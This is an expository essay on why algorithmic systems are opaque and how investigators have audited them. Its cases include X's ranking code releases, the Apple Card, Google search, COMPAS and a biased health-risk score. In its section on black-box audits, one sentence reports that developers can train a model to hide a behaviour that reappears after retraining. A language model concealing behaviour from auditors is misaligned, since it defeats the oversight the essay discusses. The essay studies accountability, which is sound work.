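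Anyone can work this out in advance for two weights, but nobody can for hundreds of millions. Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would change the learning itself. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is most convincing for the exact values of the weights. Coarser facts may still be predictable, just as ab ends up close to 1 from either of the first two starting points.

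Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases that no expert could clear up even with the best efforts, as opposed to standard opacity, where the experts do not know how the system works. It seems too early to say how much of deep learning is deeply opaque.

For accountability, opacity about how a model learned probably matters less than opacity about what it learned. A court reviewing a refused loan needs to know what the bank's model does and how the bank tested it, but rarely needs the history of each weight. Engineers need that history more, because they want to stop a bad pattern from forming again.

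Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods supply independent checks. Their example is astronomy, where several teams can reconstruct the same image in different ways. A bank has a similar check on the loans it grants, because it sees whether borrowers repay, but it has no such check on the applications it refuses.

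### What Twitter and X published

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published a large part of the code that selects posts for its "For You" feed. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, promised that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). The company, by then called X, updated this code in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a separate, rewritten version, which it expanded in May and August.

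The 2023 system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user. A neural network predicted how likely the user was to like, retweet or reply to each post, among other actions, and a formula combined these probabilities into a score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the formula multiplied the probability of a like by 0.5, a retweet by 1 and a reply by 13.5. The company calls these numbers weights, but "coefficients" is clearer because staff choose them, whereas training computes the learned weights.

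A post with a 20 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a retweet and a 1 percent chance of a reply gets 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 from these three terms. The reply contributes the most even though it is the least likely reaction. Anyone can check this sum, but the three percentages come from a neural network whose learned weights Twitter did not publish.

Narayanan explains that Twitter also stored the coefficients outside the code, because it needs to change them often, so it had to publish them separately.

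The code did reveal some choices that people could argue about. It multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. It also labelled posts by Elon Musk and by accounts on lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reports that Twitter used these labels to measure how changes to the feed affected such accounts, and that it later removed this part of the published code. Narayanan warns that doubling the score of a subscriber's post does not necessarily double its audience. A post's reach depends on how users respond to it and how the system then responds to them, and only Twitter could measure that.

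Some readers misunderstood what they found and claimed that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, when the passage concerned its audio chat rooms. Others mistook the search engine's settings for the feed's. Messing corrected both mistakes but then equated a reply with 27 retweets, where the published coefficients give 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision back through the code from the finished feed. In 13 places the trail ended at something missing from the release, such as a model, a list or a setting. They also sorted the components into four classes, from fully inspectable to only mentioned by name in the code. For example, a rule that drops every post older than 48 hours is fully inspectable. The code multiplies the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow by 0.75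 twice, a combined factor of 0.5625, but X can replace both 0.75 factors while the system is running. All 30 ranking coefficients had a default value of zero, so the code did not show their real values.

Files left over from 2023 still referred to 36 settings that the release no longer defined. An auditor who didn't check whether the current system used those files would have wrongly concluded that the settings were being kept secret. This difficulty arises even for experts who have the code in front of them, so secrecy and lack of skill don't explain it.

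X had also moved some decisions from the rules to its language model, Grok. Grok could attach labels such as "spam" and "low quality" to posts, and the code contained filters that could remove posts labelled as spam. The release did not define these labels, because Grok applies them according to its weights and instructions. The labelling and filtering were off by default, and outsiders could not tell whether X had switched them on.

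The rewritten system of 2026 relies even more on learned weights. In the text that accompanies the code, X (2026) states, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer now predicts users' reactions from what they have liked, replied to and shared. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considers the January release less transparent than one might assume. He argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content no longer has to be in the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

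Wiedemann is probably right about where a bias would now be, but reading the code cannot establish that there is one without tests of the feed itself. Wiedemann also says that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Messing gives a more cautious account, in which the labels in the 2023 code were used to measure the reach of those posts, and only press reports suggested that Twitter had boosted them.

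In May 2026 X added a trained model that outsiders can run, but it is a miniature with two layers. The accompanying text gave the scoring formula without the coefficients. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published the coefficients on 13 August, together with the code for the filters that limit a post's visibility. Antipov also lists the ranking model among the published parts, but it is unclear whether this means the weights X uses or only the model's code.

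PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* (2026) describes a new tool that can show users whether X has limited the visibility of their account or posts. Users who suspect a hidden penalty may find the tool more useful than all of the algorithm's code.

Published numbers go out of date quickly. The coefficient for a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in August 2026, according to Li and Gao. In December, Mick, a user who reads every release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had risen from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Outsiders can at least follow such changes now. The older code had received only two substantive updates since its release, although Musk had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

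Outsiders still have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish the company's entire code and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without that comparison, even a complete release would prove little about the feed people actually get.

Twitter has been least open about its data. According to Narayanan, it could not release the records of who engaged with which tweets, or the models trained on them, without violating users' privacy. Twitter suggested that outsiders train models on simulated data, which gives engineers useful practice but reveals little about the real feed. Messing noted that Twitter had just raised the price of data access for researchers to about $500,000 a year.

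| Release | Code | Ranking coefficients | Training data | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Most of the ranking code, little of the safety code | Published separately | Withheld | Withheld |
| September 2025 | Updated, with Grok labels and filters | Default values of zero | Withheld | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Rewritten | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Enlarged | Formula without values | Withheld | Miniature model only |
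| August 2026 | Enlarged again, with visibility filters | Published | Not among the parts reported | Unclear for the model in use |

The 2023 release failed Musk's own test, since nobody could work out what the feed would show without the learned weights and the user's data. Researchers could still use the release. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and ran it in a simulation calibrated with posts about the 2024 US election. They could then change the scoring formula and compare the results, which outsiders cannot do on the feed itself.

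### Public weights, undisclosed data

Developers of open-weight language models publish the learned weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, but they usually say little about the training data. An early example is xAI's Grok-1. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) describes a download of about 318 gigabytes with 314 billion weights, under a licence that also covers the code. xAI disclosed only that the training data was a large amount of text.

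Outsiders can run such a model on any input, record every activation, and alter some of the weights to see what changes. Nobody outside Twitter could do this with its 2023 ranking network. Researchers who study the insides of networks depend on this access. But publication has removed only the first of Burrell's three forms of opacity, and only for one layer.

Many questions about a model remain unanswered without its training data. A newspaper cannot reliably tell from the weights whether its articles were in the training text. If the model answers an exam question correctly, its users may not know whether it worked out the answer or was trained on the question and its solution.

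The public weights of Grok-1 do not explain X's feed either. X adapted the design of its ranking model from the Grok-1 release, but Leibniz-HBI thinks the feed probably uses a specialised model, and two models of the same design can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish the code, the data and the weights. Secrecy contributes little to the opacity of such models, but researchers studying them still face learning opacity and struggle to explain what the weights do.

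### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy for one cause of opacity may do nothing about the others. A disclosure law could require a bank to give its model's weights to an examiner, but neither the examiner nor the bank's own engineers could interpret them. Better education would help more people read code, but it would not enable them to read a billion weights. Research into how networks work internally may eventually help the examiner, but it would not help a customer if the bank refuses to disclose anything.

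| Layer | Cause of opacity | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Secrecy | Unpublished rules for safety filters | Disclosure law, or confidential access for researchers |
| Code | Lack of skill | Search settings mistaken for feed settings | Education, or help from experts |
| Code | Complexity | 615,000 lines, including leftovers from 2023 | Documentation of which parts are in use |
| Data | Secrecy | Loan histories, records of likes | Data documentation, and confidential access for examiners |
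| Data | Lack of skill | Columns of internal codes | Data documentation in plain language |
| Data | Complexity | 203 million rows | Sampling and statistical summaries |
| Weights | Secrecy | Twitter's ranking network in 2023 | Disclosure law, or the right to test the model |
| Weights | Lack of skill | A larger weight mistaken for more influence | Education, up to a point |
| Weights | Complexity | The 314 billion weights of Grok-1 | Interpretability research, or a simpler model |

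## What have investigators found when they examined such systems?

Regulators, courts and researchers have examined many of the systems that worry the critics. Some could demand a company's files and question its engineers, while others had little more than a browser extension and volunteers to install it. Their findings bear on the critics' claim that outsiders cannot check a hidden method for error, bias or self-dealing.

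### The Apple Card

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided which applicants to approve and set their credit limits. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination by a "black box" algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also received far better terms than his wife.

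For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints, and analysed it with regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay the same. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no violation of fair lending law.

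The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name factors such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had quite different credit files, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The model was therefore much less of a black box to the bank than to its customers. US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for the limits they set.

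The Department judged the bank's explanations consistent with its credit policy, but this does not establish that they accurately reflected what the model had computed. The published account does not describe how the bank arrived at the explanations or identify what caused the twentyfold gap that started the affair. The bank reviewed the two publicised cases within days and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

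The statistical result also depends on which characteristics count as "equivalent". Suppose a bank offers $10,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $2,000 to everyone else. If 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have such a mortgage, the average limit is $8,400 for men and $5,200 for women. A regression will show a large difference between the sexes if it omits the mortgage and none if it controls for it. Statistical methods can't establish which comparison is fair. The Department acknowledged that income and credit history reflect past discrimination, so even lawful scoring can perpetuate it. But it did not publish the factors it controlled for or the size of the estimates, so readers cannot repeat the test or try a different comparison.

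The inquiry led to changes. The bank had already dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing against their credit limit. In June 2020 it introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying off overdue balances, and approves them if they complete the steps. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got the card. The programme gave applicants recourse in the strict sense, and they did not need access to the model to use it.

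### How bank supervisors examine models

The Apple Card inquiry began with a public dispute. Supervisors also examine banks' models routinely, but they mainly assess how well each bank checks its own models, and they rarely publish their findings.

For fifteen years the main US guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused, was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, sound practice is to have experts challenge models, and those experts should be independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. They assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and watch for signs that it has stopped working.

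Reviewers can assess a model's design by examining its theory and assumptions. For some models, according to the new guidance, it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or to compare the model with others. A bank could therefore approve a network whose calculations nobody can follow. A bank that buys its model may not even receive the code or the training data, though under the guidance it should still develop an understanding of the product and monitor its results.

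The guidance covers AI models that predict or score, so it applies to a neural network for credit decisions, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of both. It also withdraws a 1997 guide for examiners of credit scoring models. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. In Bovens's terms, the bank still has a forum that can question it, but ignoring the guidance has no consequences by itself.

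Supervisors in other countries face the same difficulty with complex models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that many do not mention explainability but imply it by requiring boards to understand models and validators to test their logic. The guidelines also call for stricter checks on riskier models, so they require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Third-party models add to the difficulty. In a 2024 UK survey, half the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is the strictest, barring firms from treating a third-party model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

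One proposal in *Managing explanations* is close to Pasquale's idea of limiting complexity. Supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one in a range of scenarios. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly better and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent testing and an automatic halt in extreme conditions. They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and suggest allowing complex ones only for certain exposures or setting a floor below which the model's estimate cannot reduce the requirement. A bank gains from a low estimate, so a supervisor has good reason to distrust one that nobody can explain.

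The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reached similar conclusions. The consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats explainability only as a means to accountability and legal compliance. A bank might accept an opaque model for detecting fraud, where better predictions may justify it, but would need more explainability for credit decisions. Where explanations are inadequate, the draft recommends "compensating controls" such as stress tests, comparison with rival models and closer human supervision. If these don't reduce the risk enough, the bank should consider a more explainable model, even one that performs worse. The Board published the final version in October. Its twelve practices are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*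 (2026).

The draft also contains limited evidence on whether more complex models perform better. A large international bank built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing one. It did not do so consistently in tests, and its training data turned out to be unrepresentative of the data it would receive in use. The bank kept the old model. This is one anonymous case that the bank tested itself, but a supervisor could ask every bank to make this sort of comparison.

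### What investigators learned about Google's ranking

Foundem, the British search engine that "disappeared" from Google's results, eventually got an answer from the European Commission, which had the power to examine Google's internal workings. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for its treatment of rival shopping services. Its evidence included internal documents and 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries. The Commission found that Google displayed its own shopping service prominently at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the ranking algorithms that demoted rivals. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page.

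The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The finding supports a mixture of the possible explanations for Foundem's fall. Google applied a general rule that severely affected comparison sites but exempted its own service. The rule itself may not have been dishonest. It was the combination that was illegal, so the decision does not establish that Google wrote the demotion rules to harm anyone. Investigators did not have to interpret learned weights to reach this finding, because outsiders can observe an exemption for the company's own service in the results and trace it in the files.

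The US government's case against Google revealed more about the ranking system. After a trial that began in September 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google engineers had testified about a system called Navboost, which records how users respond to results and uses 13 months of their clicks to help rank pages. For years, Google representatives had played down the role of clicks. According to the ruling, Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months. According to an internal Google presentation from 2016, the company did not really understand documents and relied on watching how people reacted to them.

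In May 2024 the search consultants Rand Fishkin and Mike King published an analysis of leaked internal Google documentation, which listed 14,014 attributes that the company's systems could store about pages, sites and links, including counts of "good" and "bad" clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information. The warning was self-serving, but it was correct, because the documentation named attributes without giving their weights. An attribute's presence in the list does not establish that Google uses it for ranking, just as the leftover settings in X's code did not show what X's feed was doing.

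In an interview that became an exhibit in the remedies stage of the US case, the Google engineer HJ Kim explained that people design the great majority of ranking signals by hand, so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. Pandu Nayak, a vice president for search, had testified at the trial that handing all of ranking to deep learning would be risky because the result would be very hard to control. Google does use deep networks for parts of ranking. But these statements support Pasquale's view that its methods were obscure to outsiders mainly because of secrecy. They also suggest that Google, with excellent engineers and a great deal of money at stake, saw practical value in being able to understand its own system.

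In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, but not to publish its algorithms. The order was meant to help rivals build better search engines, and website owners will not learn from it why their sites dropped in the rankings.

The American case also largely didn't address bias. It mainly concerned the payments Google made to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Before the trial, Mehta had dismissed a claim by a group of states that the design of Google's results pages unlawfully harmed specialised services such as Yelp and Expedia. So the court learned a lot about how ranking worked, but chiefly to decide how much the data were worth to competitors.

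### Testing feeds without the platform's help

Researchers who study social media feeds usually can't subpoena the company or inspect its ranking model, but they can compare what the feed shows with what a simpler rule would have shown. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with about 800 Twitter users in February 2023, before the company released any code (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first tweets in each person's personalised feed and the most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about both sets without Twitter's involvement.

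Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 percent of the algorithm's political tweets and 38 percent of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets. The comparison shows how the ranking changed these users' feeds, even without an explanation of how the network works internally. It can't show whether anyone at Twitter wanted this result, because a system trained to predict replies could produce it without anyone intending it.

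In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether such content changes people's feelings towards the opposing party. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others' before the feeds appeared on screen. After ten days, participants who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to the change that normally takes about three years in the United States.

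Two points is a modest effect, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The experiment also measured the effect of a type of post, but not how much X's own ranking promotes it. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question by comparing the two feeds X offers. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

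Because of that asymmetry, an audit that switches an algorithm off may miss effects that have already happened. This may help explain why Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta during the 2020 election, found no measurable change in polarisation when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Working with Meta gave them far more participants and much better data than an outsider could get, but the company still controlled the system they were measuring. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta's emergency measures against misinformation around the election had changed the ordinary feed during the experiment.

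The European Union has tried to make access a legal duty. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use data that is already publicly accessible. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content.

The European Commission first fined a platform under the act on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. One ground was that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its procedures unnecessarily hindered them. The others were the misleading design of the blue tick and an inadequate archive of advertisements. The Commission therefore penalised X partly for making it harder to investigate questions such as whether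 its feed favoured anyone, which is about as close as a regulator has come to acting on Pasquale's complaint about secrecy itself. It did not rule on whether the feed did favour anyone.

### A health score with the wrong target

One of the most instructive audits examined a score that hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied it at a large teaching hospital. They had a combination of information that few outside researchers ever get: the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, medical records showing how ill these patients were, and what the developers had trained the program to predict.

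Patients in the top 3 percent of scores were automatically considered for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the scoring software did not use race as an input.

This happened because the developers had trained the program to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. At the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an examiner who checked only that accuracy would have passed it.

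To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then found that a target combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

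This fault became visible only when someone compared the score with a measure of what it was supposed to represent. Reading the weights would probably not have helped, because they could show that past spending raised the score, which would look sensible to most readers. Lenders similarly choose what to measure when they define a default.

The method relies on medical records, which contain only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients with less access to care also have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the study could measure.

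### Checking a system without publishing it

These inquiries needed information that companies would rather keep private. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that some checks do not require it. They think publishing source code is often unnecessary and often insufficient, and propose that operators prove certain facts about their decisions while keeping the method secret.

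For the lender with the toy network, the procedure could work as follows:

1. Before deciding any applications, the lender fixes its formulas, weights and cut-off, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to them. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the rule but would no longer match if the lender changed it.
2. For each applicant, the lender publishes a similar commitment to the income, debt and missed payments it used, and to the decision.
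3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, produces this decision. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule.
4. The applicant receives the key to their own inputs and can see whether the lender recorded them correctly. A court can order the lender to open the commitment to the rule as well.

If the lender secretly used a higher cut-off for one applicant, it could not produce a valid proof. A valid proof guarantees what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the operator applied the same rule to everyone and chose it before seeing the cases. This kind of proof could also settle whether X runs the code it publishes, although generating one for a large neural network takes far more computing than running the network.

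Procedural regularity is little evidence that the rule is a good one. An operator can sometimes prove other properties, such as that the rule ignores a particular feature. The maker of the health score could have proved that it ignored race, but the proof would have been valid and irrelevant. Kroll and colleagues accept that someone must still decide which properties matter, and they expect oversight bodies to keep reviewing the rules themselves.

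The most direct criticism of testing from outside comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), whose title, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gives their conclusion. They distinguish kinds of access, which for a lender's model would allow an examiner to do roughly this:

| Kind of access | What an examiner could do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit invented applicants and record the scores |
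| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as certain activations |
| White-box | Read, run and alter all the weights, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documentation and the lender's own test results |

In the toy network, a single missed payment decides the case for an applicant with €20,000 of debt, but a black-box test can miss this. An examiner who submits pairs of applicants without debts, one with a clean record and the other with one or two missed payments, will find no difference in their scores and might reasonably conclude that missed payments do not matter. Someone who can read h2 = max(0, d + m − 2) sees the effect at once. With three features, an examiner could test more combinations, but for a model the size of Nubank's, no list of test cases comes near to covering them all.

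White-box access lets an examiner search a large network more efficiently, though it does not make the network readable. The examiner can use the weights to calculate which small change to an input would move the score most, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also note that developers can train a model to hide a behaviour, which may then reappear after slight retraining. Companies object that such access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that examiners could work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, legally bound to confidentiality, much as Pasquale's trusted examiners would.

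The inquiries into credit, search, feeds and health suggest that the last row of the table deserves at least as much attention as the weights. The New York regulator needed the bank's records of applicants, the European Commission needed Google's files, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know the training target and the patients' actual illnesses, none of which white-box access alone would have given them.

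These investigations depend on someone having the power to demand access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited privacy, though the volunteers had agreed to take part. A company can also change its interface so that an extension stops working, or raise the price of its data, as Twitter did. The researchers may have no legal claim, and readers will not learn what the audit would have found.

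## Does an accurate model have to be opaque?

Pasquale would let a bank keep a model that nobody can follow only if it brings a substantial gain, and some supervisors might ask developers to demonstrate such a gain against a simpler model. How much effect these rules would have depends on how often complex models predict better than simple ones. Many engineers assume they nearly always do. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated this assumption with a chart on which methods that are easier to explain predict less well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes.

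Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than build opaque ones and explain them afterwards. Her strongest evidence concerns tabular data, in which each row is a person or thing and each column a meaningful feature, such as income. On such data, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if someone has prepared the features well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data, which is easier with a model that people can follow.

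Her objection to post-hoc explanations is partly logical. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model in readable form, so nobody would need the original. One that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. The objection is strongest against explanations that summarise a whole model. A bank explaining a single refusal needs to be right only about that applicant, though it still has to establish that its explanation is correct.

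Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She expects vendors to be unenthusiastic, because it is hard to charge for a model simple enough for a customer to copy onto a card.

### COMPAS and the three rules

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that rates the risk that a defendant will offend again. US courts use it in decisions on bail and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias and published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers have since used these data to ask whether the courts needed a secret score.

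*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents three rules that do about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest.

Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

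share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest value that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach. If that value is no better than that of the best complete list so far, the program discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When the search ends, the researchers know that no other list made from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data.

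Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants that included sex, age and criminal history. Chicago Booth reports that Dressel and Farid also trained a model on only two features, age and number of previous convictions, and that it did slightly better than COMPAS. Dressel told Route Fifty's *Study* (2018) that accuracy stayed at about 65 percent even when they added data and complexity.

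| Alternative to COMPAS | Accuracy of the alternative | Accuracy of COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list (Angelino and colleagues) | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Logistic regression with seven features (Dressel and Farid) | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people (Dressel and Farid) | 67% | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, in a later replication | 68% | 65% |

The figures for the seven-feature model come from Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* The differences in the first three rows are too small to mean much. In the first row, for instance, accuracy varied by nearly two points between test samples.

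The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, disputed the study. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it said that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid mentioned, and that most of the others are used to assess what help a defendant needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-feature model on the same data they used to build it, which would overstate the model's accuracy. This objection does not apply to the three-rule list, because Angelino and colleagues tested it on defendants whose data they had not used to build it.

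Both figures for the number of inputs seem misleading. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the formula in the company's documentation. It combines questionnaire items into subscales, such as "history of violence", multiplies each subscale and two ages by weights, and adds the results. By their count, the general score and the violence score each use 26 items plus the two ages. This weakens Rudin's own argument that if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. With 130 entries, 73 percent of questionnaires would contain an error, but with 28 entries, 25 percent would.

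COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps the details secret. It is not a neural network, and no standard learning algorithm produced it. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

The secrecy also made it hard to investigate the charge of bias. According to the documentation, the score depends linearly on age. Rudin and colleagues checked this by plotting the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with a first arrest and no other risk factors. These scores fall by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. ProPublica's analysis assumed a linear relationship, so its finding that race affected the score after allowing for criminal history may be wrong. But Rudin and colleagues cannot verify their reconstruction, since they have not seen the formula.

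None of these predictions is very good. In the sample of 1,000 defendants, 48 percent reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 52 percent of the time. Counting right and wrong answers also hides some differences between the methods. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, tested whether the predicted probabilities were reliable, for example, whether about 30 percent of the people rated at 30 percent risk reoffended. The lay people's pooled answers did poorly. Logistic regression did much better, and boosted trees, which are harder to follow, did slightly better still. That last improvement might matter to a lender who sets interest rates by risk.

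The lay people also had an easier task than a judge has. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that the volunteers saw only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, replicated the original result but found that statistical models beat lay people on three other sets of cases. The models got better at ranking people by risk when given ten more facts about each person, so the ceiling of about 65 percent is probably specific to the Broward County data. These results are a good reason to prefer a statistical model to untrained volunteers, but hardly a reason to prefer an opaque one, since Lin and colleagues' model was a logistic regression.

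### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, not that the world is simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Let L(f) be the share of training cases that a model f gets wrong, and let f* be the model with the lowest share. The Rashomon set consists of every model f for which

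L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 20 percent of past borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21 percent or fewer.

The toy loan network refuses one of the four applicants in its table and approves the other three. The points score x − 3d − 2m + 4 gives the same applicants −1, 1, 5 and 7, so with the same cut-off of 1 it makes the same four decisions. If a lender's records contained only people like these, the network and the points score would be equally accurate, so the lender could use the points score, which is simpler.

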